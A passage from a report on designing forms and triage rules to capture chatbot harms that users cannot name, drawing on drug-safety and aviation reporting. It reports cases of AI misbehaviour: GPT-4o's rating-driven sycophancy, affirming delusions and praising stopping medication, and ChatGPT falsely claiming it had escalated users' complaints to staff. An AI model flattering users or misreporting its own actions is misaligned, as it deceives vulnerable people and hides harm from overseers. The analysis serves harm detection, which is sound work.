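Strict rules for incidents therefore seem right, as long as databases can record doubtful cases separately. The AI Incident Database can already do this, because its definition of an "issue" includes alleged harm that has yet to "be detected". Editors could file early reports of an unfamiliar harm as issues, without adding to the incident count, and reread them as more arrived. But an issue must begin with a source that someone can link to, so the first accounts would have to come from a channel that accepts them directly from the people affected.

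## Designing a report form that asks for no category

People who can't name a harm they experienced need a form they can submit without saying what kind of harm it was. Its designers must also decide who may report, what to ask first, when to show a list of harms, what background to record and how staff can return to a report later. Each choice reduces privacy, takes staff time or lets in more false reports. People who run reporting systems in medicine and aviation have dealt with these choices for decades.

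A report form is useful even when a company has automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Someone has to define a fault before a monitor can detect it, so the share of incidents that people have to report is probably higher for harms that nobody has defined.

### Who may report

In 2003, Britain's Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected side effects of medicines accepted reports from health professionals but not directly from patients. *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users* (Medawar and Herxheimer, 2003) reports the regulator's view that "medical interpretation of the suspected reaction is vital". It cites a 1996 Dutch study in which patients identified nine new suspected reactions to the antidepressant paroxetine as often as professionals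 did, and generally sooner. By 2004 the regulator had accepted a recommendation to let patients report directly.

A relative may notice harm from a chatbot before the user does. The best evidence comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that collected accounts of mental health harm through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts (55.1%).

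| Coded as present | First-hand reports | Second-hand reports |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

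Loss of insight means that people can't see that something is wrong with their own thinking. Morrin and colleagues suggest that it could explain the gap of 37.9 percentage points, because people in the middle of a delusion would seldom recognise or report it. They add that second-hand reports may concern more severe or more conspicuous cases. Nobody matched first-hand and second-hand accounts of the same person, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

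Relatives miss things too. A fifth of the first-hand reports described a chatbot encouraging harm, but only one of the 90 second-hand reports did, presumably because relatives rarely see the conversations. But four second-hand reports described suicides, which the people who died could not report themselves. A form that excludes either group will therefore miss some harms.

A second-hand reporter discloses details of someone else's health and private life without that person's consent, and may have a motive to exaggerate. Three of the second-hand reporters were ex-partners, and the harms on the form included divorce and loss of child custody, so someone could use a report against a former partner in family court. The form can ask reporters how they know what they describe and tell them not to name the other person. Staff can then use the report to decide what to investigate without treating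 it as a finding about an individual. They also need to check whether two reports, such as one from a mother and one from her son, describe the same events.

The percentages in the table don't show how common these harms are among chatbot users, because they cover only people who found a support group's website and already believed that a chatbot had harmed someone's mental health. A user whose trouble didn't seem to be about mental health had little reason to fill in the form. An operator looking for unnamed harms should therefore invite reports of anything that seemed wrong, even though many will be about unrelated problems such as billing.

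### Starting with what happened

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) v-safe programme texted health surveys to vaccinated people who had signed up. In *Freedom Coalition of Doctors for Choice v. CDC* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas describes a list of ten symptoms to tick and an optional text field for any others. *Reactogenicity of Simultaneous COVID-19 mRNA Booster and Influenza Vaccination in the US* lists the general symptoms in the first week's surveys, which included chills, headache, abdominal pain and rash. None of them was menstrual, so people whose periods changed had to use the text field to report it.

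The review *Menstrual Disorders Following Covid 19 Vaccination in Women of Reproductive Age* includes a 2022 study by Karen Wong and colleagues of 62,679 people who had reported menstrual changes or vaginal bleeding to v-safe. Most mentioned the timing of their periods or the severity of their symptoms, and about 4% reported bleeding after menopause. If the CDC had thought to include a question about periods, it might have missed the people who bled after menopause.

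These people had ordinary words for what had happened to them, but the form had no category for it. The case is therefore good evidence that a text field can make up for a missing category, but weaker evidence that it helps people who can't describe their experience. The total doesn't give a rate, because nobody asked the other participants about their periods, and some may have had changes they didn't report.

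There were also early signs outside the text field. *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* reports that many people began sharing such experiences early in 2021. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study* notes that by April 2022 more than 11,000 people had reported menstrual problems to a separate American system that doesn't actively collect information about menstrual cycles. A text field shortens the detection lag only if somebody reads the entries as they arrive.

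In a similar survey in Israel, the text field added little. *Immediate side effects of Comirnaty COVID-19 vaccine* (Shapiro Ben David, Baruch Gez and colleagues, 2022) reports on 301,537 people who answered questions from their health provider. The survey listed known symptoms and ended with a text field. Staff read the comments every day for the first two weeks. Only 6,468 people, about 2%, wrote anything. A third of them mentioned pain at the injection site, and most expanded on a symptom from the list. The survey did detect one side effect that had not been reported before, tingling in the face, which 0.7% of respondents had after the first dose and 1.1% after the second. The researchers found no other unexpected effects in the comments.

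The list may have taught people what kind of answer to give, or there may have been nothing else to find. But v-safe also used a list, so timing probably explains more of the difference. The Israeli provider sent its survey once, three days after each dose, and the link expired after 48 hours. Few people would have noticed a change in their cycle by then, whereas v-safe kept sending surveys for a year. Some chatbot harms also take months to develop, so a form that people can use only right after a conversation would miss them.

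The wording of the open question also matters, and "What happened?" makes fewer assumptions than a question about a particular kind of harm. The Human Line Project's form for second-hand reports first required relatives to say whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or real. It then asked how the person's behaviour or emotions had changed "after connecting with the AI". If a man had lost his savings on a chatbot's advice but his mood was much the same as ever, his sister would have had to distort the story to fit these questions.

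Reading the answers takes time. V-safe received about 7.8 million text entries. When a group of doctors sued to obtain them, the CDC estimated that one analyst would need 59 years to review them all for private information, according to the US Department of Justice's summary of *Freedom Coal. of Doctors for Choice v. CDC* (2024). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is slightly less than a minute per entry. The judge was not persuaded and thought software could do much of the work. But the entries were at most 250 characters long, and the analyst would only have been looking for personal details. If a form brings in 200 longer accounts a week and two people each spend 15 minutes on every one, the reading takes 100 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs.

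### When to show a list of harms

The second-hand form also had a list of harms to tick: hospitalisation, arrest, psychosis, delusions, anxiety, deaths, addictions, financial loss, loss of job, loss of home, loss of child custody, divorce, isolation and "other". A relative can observe an arrest or a divorce, but psychosis and delusions are clinical judgments. A mother who had thought of her son as obsessed might read the word "delusions", start to think of him as deluded, and then remember the past months differently. The list came after the long written answer, but it could still influence that answer if people could read ahead or go back and change what they wrote.

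The results give some reason to suspect that the questions influenced the answers. Isolation appeared on the form twice, in its own question and in the list, and 84.4% of second-hand reports mentioned it. The form also had a direct question about belief in a conscious AI, the most common theme among the delusions. But hospital admission and anxiety were on the list too, and the second-hand figures for both were within about two points of the first-hand ones, so the list can't have inflated everything. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of reporters differed in many ways besides the form they filled in.

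People often leave out relevant information when a form doesn't ask for it. The second-hand form had no question about earlier diagnoses, and only 8.9% of those reports mentioned a psychiatric one, compared with 54.7% of first-hand reports. Relatives may not always have known, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dropping lists altogether would therefore lose a good deal of information about known harms.

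A sensible compromise is to save the written account before showing a list of harms, and not let the reporter go back to edit the account. The operator can then measure the list's influence by counting how often people tick a harm they hadn't mentioned in their account. The list should include "none of these fits" as well as "other", since "other" suggests that the harm is a minor variation on the rest. It should leave out disputed labels such as "AI psychosis", and ticking a box should be optional.

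Staff can still make a free-text account less useful by the way they file it. In October 2002 the BBC broadcast a documentary about paroxetine, sold in Britain as Seroxat, and received 1,374 emails about it. *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs* (Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues, 2002) compared the emails with messages from an online forum about coming off the drug. In both, the most common and distinctive complaint about withdrawal was what users called "electric head", shocks in the head along with a whooshing sensation. Users found it hard to explain, and some doctors told them their anxiety was returning. One forum user described "little electric misfirings" and compared them to the brain having goose pimples. V-safe's limit of 250 characters would have cut that message off just before "misfirings".

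Some doctors had passed these descriptions on. The regulator had filed 52 Yellow Card reports of electric shock sensations after patients stopped paroxetine under "paraesthesia", the medical term for tingling or pins and needles. Seven other entries for "electric shock" were under "Injury and Poisoning", a heading suited to shocks from a live wire. In February 1993 the regulator's newsletter summarised the first 78 withdrawal reports as including dizziness, sweating, nausea, insomnia, tremor and confusion. Medawar and Herxheimer later obtained records of individual cases and found electric shocks in five of those 78, more than mentioned insomnia, tremor or confusion.

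More than 11 years after the newsletter, the regulator, by then called the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), agreed in a letter that "paraesthesia" did not accurately reflect what people had reported. The MHRA (2004) corrected the entries that implied contact with mains electricity, and promised to ask the body that maintains the international dictionary of medical terms for a better code. "Electric shock sensation" has since become a separate term, and *Analysis of Adverse Reactions Associated with the Use of Crataegus-Containing Herbal Products* lists it as one in a table of side effects.

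The people who emailed the BBC were not a typical group of patients, and the BBC had paid Medawar and Herxheimer to analyse the messages. But the MHRA confirmed the filing error, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on that sample. The MHRA also reasonably defended its methods, arguing that standard terms bring together reports from people who use different words, and that staff could always open an image of the original card. But staff have no reason to open the image when the code makes an odd symptom look familiar.

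Filing everything under the reporter's exact words would cause the opposite problem. Medawar and Herxheimer warn that separate codes for anxiety, nervousness, restlessness and agitation can hide a connection between them. A better system keeps the full text and adds a provisional code that staff can change. When staff keep the detail, a few reports can be enough to draw attention to a symptom. *Intensive monitoring of duloxetine*, a Dutch study that followed users of another antidepressant online, highlighted two reports of electric shocks, although the official assessment of the drug mentioned only paraesthesia.

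### Recording the circumstances

A form can collect a precise date and still mislead. The Yellow Card database calculated the onset of a reaction from the day the patient started the drug. One record gave an onset of 181 days for a man who had hanged himself, though according to its text he had abruptly stopped taking paroxetine four days earlier. When Medawar and Herxheimer reread 91 reports of suicidal behaviour, they linked at least half to the first week of treatment, an increase in dose or severe withdrawal. Such reports can't prove that the drug was the cause, as the MHRA pointed out, but the calculated dates had hidden a pattern worth investigating.

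A change that a user notices may come from the company that runs the AI product. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. That month the company also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms in their sample mostly began in the second and third quarters of 2025, but they caution that chatbot use was also growing. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a month. A form should ask when the person started using the product and when the product or the person seemed to change. Users don't need to know the version number, because the operator can often work it out from the date.

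Asking what prompted the report also helps. Research publicised by the University of Bristol found that doctors' reports about paroxetine rose suddenly after each of three BBC programmes, whereas five regulatory announcements in the same period raised them by only 5%. A surge after a news story may consist of old cases that people have just recognised, and staff who don't know about the story may think a new fault caused the surge.

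Extracts from the conversation are the most useful context and the most intrusive. They can show whether a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medication, but they may also contain a friend's secrets or an employer's documents. The form should make extracts optional and let people choose which passage to share.

People will include private details even if nobody asks for them. About 7% of v-safe's text entries were expected to contain some, such as names, birth dates and social security numbers. Software can find most of these. It is less likely to flag a phrase like "the only vet in our village", which also identifies someone, so a person should read each account before anyone outside the team sees it.

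### Going back to the reporter

Morrin and colleagues excluded 42 of 137 first-hand responses and 10 of 100 second-hand responses because they were empty, duplicated or short of detail. That was reasonable for a study of delusions, but a person who can't describe a harm may well send in a report that is short of detail. The researchers couldn't ask for more because the Human Line Project had removed all identifying information, to protect privacy, before handing over the reports.

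More detail might also have helped the raters. They agreed about the presence of delusions in 70.8% of reports (kappa 0.52), and a third rater settled the disagreements. Morrin and colleagues suggest that agreement was difficult because brief accounts did not always describe how firmly people held a belief or whether they had tested it. One follow-up question could have covered either point. The raters did distinguish "not mentioned" from "explicitly absent", which is a good rule because it avoids recording a missing detail as a "no".

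NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics fill in some fixed fields about the flight, then describe in their own words what happened, why, and what they did about it. Expert analysts read the narratives and may telephone a reporter to clear something up. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove identifying details from the account they keep. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

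Pilots therefore have a strong reason to be candid, but analysts can't call them back after returning the name. This works for a near miss on a runway, which an expert can usually understand after one conversation, but less well for an unnamed harm, because staff may not think of the right question until a similar report arrives a year later. Chatbot users also don't share a technical vocabulary the way pilots do, so their narratives will need more clarification.

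A form for unnamed harms could give each reporter a random code and a private page where staff can leave questions. People could then reply without giving a name or an email address. A controlling partner might find the code, so the page should show only the latest question and never the original report. Anonymity also makes false reports easier to send. Staff can limit the damage by looking for copied wording and by asking a follow-up question that someone who invented a story is unlikely to answer well. They shouldn't accuse a company based on one anonymous report.

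Staff can't follow up every report. The MHRA sought more information on 38 of the 91 reports of suicidal behaviour linked to paroxetine, and considered that rate normal. To find unnamed harms, staff should prioritise accounts that two readers would file differently, along with anything dangerous. Medawar and colleagues recommend giving all the reports about one group of drugs to one or two people. They noticed new patterns in the BBC emails by reading them in bulk, which they thought might work better than reading the same reports as they trickled in. Nobody had tested this, but they proposed a simple test in which experts would assess a set of reports spread out over time, then assess them again after reading them all within a few hours.

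### A form with ten questions

The form below combines these choices. It should list emergency contacts above the first question, because staff may not read a report for days. People should be able to write in any language or record their answers, and to skip every question except the first.

1. What happened? Use your own words. You don't need to know what to call it.
2. Did this happen to you or to someone else? If to someone else, how do you know about it? Please don't give their name.
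3. When did you first feel that something wasn't right, and what made you feel that?
4. What is different now, for better or worse?
5. What else was going on at the time that might explain it?
6. Which product was it? When did you, or they, start using it, and did it seem to change at any point?
7. If you had to explain this to a friend, what would you compare it to? Did you think of that comparison yourself, or hear it somewhere?
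8. Is there part of a conversation or anything else that you would like to show us?
9. What made you decide to report this today? May we leave you a question on your private page?
10. (On a new page, after the form has saved the other answers.) Do any of these descriptions fit? You can tick several, or "none of these fits".

Suppose a woman called Maya fills in the form about her father, who lives alone, far from her. She answers the first question: "Dad's emails got better this year. They were longer and warmer and he remembered everyone's birthday. In August I went to stay and he couldn't tell me anything he'd written. The doctor thinks his memory has been going since the winter. The chatbot was writing to us. I'm not saying it did anything wrong, but we lost eight months."

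She heard about the diagnosis at the appointment and has seen the drafts on her father's computer. She admits under question 5 that she had visited less than usual. She offers a comparison of her own, "a ventriloquist". She writes only the name of the email program under question 6 and ticks "none of these fits" on the last page.

On the Human Line Project's list, Maya might have ticked "isolation" or "other", and neither would have been very informative. Here, one reader suggests "overreliance on AI" as a provisional code. The second reader disagrees because Maya's father may have relied on the program sensibly, and the family bore part of the harm. They record both opinions and leave a question on Maya's page asking how, before this year, she would have known that something was wrong. She replies that her aunt had dementia, and that the family realised it when the aunt's letters became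 repetitive.

At most, Maya's account shows that fluent emails delayed her father's diagnosis, and her own absence may have delayed it too. It doesn't show that the chatbot affected his memory, and she never claimed that it did. Staff keep the report open and take no action against the company.

Five months later, the reader who handles email assistants gets a report from a man whose business partner had been drinking heavily. The partner's messages to clients had stayed polite and punctual, so nobody stepped in until he crashed his car. A search for "memory" or "dementia" would not have connected the two reports, but the reader remembers Maya's. The man says his partner's program had started drafting replies after an update. The reader asks Maya whether her father had turned on the feature himself. She checks and finds that it arrived in an update in January.

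## Interpreting ratings, complaints and support tickets

Most people who have a bad experience with a chatbot will never see a form like the one Maya filled in. They may press a thumbs-down button, write to customer support, complain to a regulator or stop using the product. Companies collect many of these signals, mostly to improve products and close tickets. The signals can miss a harm that users have no name for, and some can make a harmful change look like an improvement.

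| Signal | What it measures | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user liked an answer at the time | The user likes something that later hurts them |
| Usage and return visits | How much people use the product | A dependent user looks like a satisfied one |
| Support ticket | A problem the user thinks the company can fix | Staff respond to the nearest familiar problem |
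| Complaint to a regulator | A grievance serious enough to write down | Nobody has checked the account, and most people never complain |
| Testers' impressions | Whether the system seems wrong to people who know it well | Managers discount an impression that no figure supports |

### How ratings helped to launch a sycophantic model

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Late in training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

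An example with invented numbers shows what such a change can do. A user announces a plan to quit a job and live off an untested business idea. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the original signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher if only the original signal counts. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 and the flattering one 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training would then favour flattery without anyone having decided that it should.

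OpenAI believes something like this happened. In its early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides the thumbs ratings, the update included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The company then ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

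OpenAI already had the concept of sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests that a model had to go through before launch measured it. The testers noticed a problem but described it as a matter of style. Similarly, Anna, the student, knew what discrimination was but didn't recognise it when it happened to her.

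Managers chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users had reported by then. ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, and it had said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

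Flattery that crude is easy to spot, which helps explain why the problem came to light within days. A milder version might have lasted much longer. Signs had already appeared in March, a month before the update, according to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries that *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces in part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

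Those emails came from users who were delighted with the product, so a search of complaints and thumbs-down ratings would have missed them. Anyone looking for harms that users can't name should also read positive feedback.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models before launch, add tests for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

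There is little public evidence about whether OpenAI improved its launch process. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI was again promising to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. That suggests the problem had outlasted the rollback, but a model can remain sycophantic even if the launch process has improved.

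Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI itself. Santa Clara University quotes a warning from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that AI companies tend to publish material suggesting "they are on top of mental health impacts". The clearest evidence that OpenAI had kept its main promise would be a launch that it delayed because testers were uneasy, despite good ratings. Outsiders would probably learn of such a delay only if the company announced it.

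### What Claude users rated highly

Was GPT-4o an exception, or do users generally approve of conversations that may harm them? *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic. They looked for conversations with the potential to "disempower" users by leading them to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They measured potential because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next.

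| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many personal decisions and actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

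The rates for value judgments and actions come from an online summary of the research, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions can be slightly higher than the rate of severe cases. That figure for actions is probably too low, because the researchers could count a case only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation.

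These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Language models did the classifying, and more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). This is a loose standard, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

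For users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. What happened after users had acted on the advice, or had otherwise been affected by it, depended on the kind of distortion:

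- Where users had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, ratings were still above average. Most of these users went on believing.
- Where users had acted against their own values, ratings were well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted for a partner or relative and regretted it at once. One phrase typical of these conversations was "it wasn't me".
- Ratings were also well below average where users had adopted value judgments that weren't their own.

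The low ratings are partly a product of the method, so they don't show that the thumbs-down button eventually works. The classifier often recognised these cases because the user had expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a poor rating. Users who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation would not appear among these cases. The button therefore records some harms that people recognise afterwards, but it is of little use for detecting false beliefs that they still hold.

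Even if every harmed user pressed thumbs-down, the average rating would hardly change. Suppose 80% of rated conversations normally get a thumbs-up, and conversations with severe potential for reality distortion are as common among rated conversations as among the rest. If all these severe conversations got a thumbs-down instead, the figure would fall to about 79.94%, a change too small to notice in a weekly report. A company would do better to look at ratings within sensitive topics, and to ask some users for a second rating a week later, when they know how the advice turned out.

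Poor ratings also affect a model only if training uses them. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and provides a reward signal in training. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. This did little to reduce disempowering answers. It also did not make them much more common, so this preference model did not favour them as strongly as raw ratings would suggest.

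### Experiments on flattery and judgment

The Claude ratings can't show that distortion itself pleased users. People who rate conversations are unusual, and those asking for relationship advice may rate more generously than those fixing a bug, though the pattern held across topics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to a flattering or an unflattering AI.

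They first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all 2,000 posters were, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

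The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
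|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, even though these replies made them less willing to apologise. They were also about 13% more willing to return to the same source for advice, and often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive. The sycophantic replies would therefore have won more thumbs-up ratings, and participants had no apparent reason to report them.

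Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, without a neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap between the two conditions may therefore come from the disapproving replies. That possibility matters less for the imagined conflicts, in which the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would not have helped them. The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange, so they don't show whether anyone lost a friend.

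### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Written complaints are a better place than ratings to look for unnamed harms, because people who write a complaint have at least decided that something is wrong. But their accounts are harder to verify. The FTC removed identifying details from the 93 ChatGPT complaints before Gizmodo received them, so reporters couldn't check the accounts with the people who wrote them.

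In April 2025 a user in Washington state complained of "post-recursion trauma". By the user's account, ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed over 57 minutes and 71 exchanges that they were not hallucinating and that their insights were sound. It then said that its confirmations might have been hallucinations. In plainer terms, the complaint describes a person who doubted their own mind, asked ChatGPT for reassurance, got it for nearly an hour, and then lost it.

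The vocabulary may not be the user's own. The complaint ends with the claim that it is testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote some of it. Staff should ask whether the person coined a strange term or picked it up from the chatbot.

Over three days in April 2025, ChatGPT allegedly told a Pennsylvania user with dangerously high blood pressure that it had referred the user's case to human support staff, was contacting them every hour, and had saved the user's writing. The user waited for help that never came, then got back mostly blank documents and fragments. According to the user's complaint, ChatGPT later said it had contacted nobody.

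This alleged behaviour would also reduce the number of reports about it, because people who believe that a chatbot has passed on their complaint have less reason to send it themselves. A single unverified complaint can't establish that this happens, but another case provides better evidence.

### Allan Brooks's reports to OpenAI

Allan Brooks runs a small recruiting business in Ontario. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and the conversation grew to more than a million words and 300 hours. ChatGPT's responses convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics and that the world's safety depended on what he did next. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and other authorities to warn them of security flaws. After about three weeks, he described his discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was real at close to zero.

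Brooks first tried to report the problem through ChatGPT. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later that it had submitted several critical flags. Adler, who read the whole conversation, knew that ChatGPT could not do this when he worked at OpenAI. But he found its claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had since gained the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025).

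Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. *Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's account of the exchange. Brooks reported a "severe psychological impact" and offered full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the details it remembered about him. He answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about hallucination that encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or otherwise problematic answer.

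Brooks named the harm, described what the chatbot had done and said who ought to deal with it. The company had no category that fitted his complaint, just as the police form had none that fitted Joe's in McEwan's novel. Support staff apparently had standard replies about personalisation and hallucination, and used the ones that seemed closest. The advice to press thumbs-down was especially poor, because OpenAI had acknowledged only weeks earlier that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and because a rating of one answer could hardly convey what had happened over three weeks.

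Adler also ran OpenAI's own tools for detecting delusion-related behaviour on one of the conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The tools flagged 83% of the messages for "over-validation" and 86% for unwavering agreement. He concluded that OpenAI had tools capable of detecting the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. The percentages alone don't show how well the tools would have singled out Brooks, because that also depends on how often they flag ordinary conversations.

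Brooks is now suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* includes a very different reply from support, in which an agent eventually wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and revealed a critical failure in the company's safeguards. The complaint presents one side's case and contains at least one clear mistake, since it attributes what appear to be the findings of Cheng and colleagues to OpenAI's own research. The claims about Brooks should therefore be sorted by the evidence behind them.

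| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT said it had reported the conversation | The transcript, which Adler read | Established |
| ChatGPT could not do so | OpenAI's answer to Adler | Established |
| Support first offered advice on personalisation | Adler's account, with quotations from the emails | Well supported |
| An agent later admitted a critical failure | A quotation in the lawsuit | Alleged, but easy to check |
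| ChatGPT caused the delusions | The transcript and the timing | Plausible, not established |
| OpenAI knew that its design would cause psychosis | The lawsuit | Alleged |

The established facts make the Pennsylvania complaint somewhat more credible, because ChatGPT made the same kind of false claim to both users within two months. Adler mentions a third user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Someone who saw only one of these cases might have classified it as lost files, hallucination or mental illness. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that affected users have begun to compare their experiences in a support group.

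### A triage rule for vague reports

Support staff need a quick way to decide which odd messages deserve a closer look. The rule below is an untested proposal based on these cases. Staff would apply it to praise as well as complaints before choosing a category.

1. Might someone be in danger now? If so, a trained person responds the same day, whatever the other answers are.
2. Does the message describe something the system said or did that staff could check?
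3. Does it describe a change in someone's life outside the conversation, such as lost sleep, money or friends?
4. Would two readers file it under different headings?

If the answer to at least two of questions 2 to 4 is yes, someone investigates. If only one is yes, staff keep the message, ask the sender one question and reread the message whenever a similar one arrives. If none is yes, they handle it in the usual way. Invented words don't count for or against a report. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour doesn't either, because a sycophantic model may agree with whatever the user says, including an accusation.

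In the Washington complaint, the user reported derealisation, a feeling that the world isn't real, and had been asking ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating. Somebody trained should contact them that day. The complaint also goes to an investigator, for three reasons. It gives the date and length of the conversation, so staff could check the alleged reversal. The user says they no longer trust their own thinking, which is a change outside the conversation. And one reader might file the complaint under false information while another files it under mental health. The investigator asks for permission to read the conversation. Finding the reversal there would establish what ChatGPT did, but not that it caused the symptoms, which may have begun before the conversation.

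In a February 2025 complaint to the FTC, a self-described independent researcher said that ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and to being "programmed to deceive users". The complaint shows no sign of immediate danger. Staff could check whether the chatbot said this, so the answer to question 2 is yes. But the complaint, as Gizmodo prints it, mentions no effect on anyone's life, and most readers would classify it as a complaint about false information. Because only one answer is yes, staff keep the complaint and ask what the researcher had said just before the admission.

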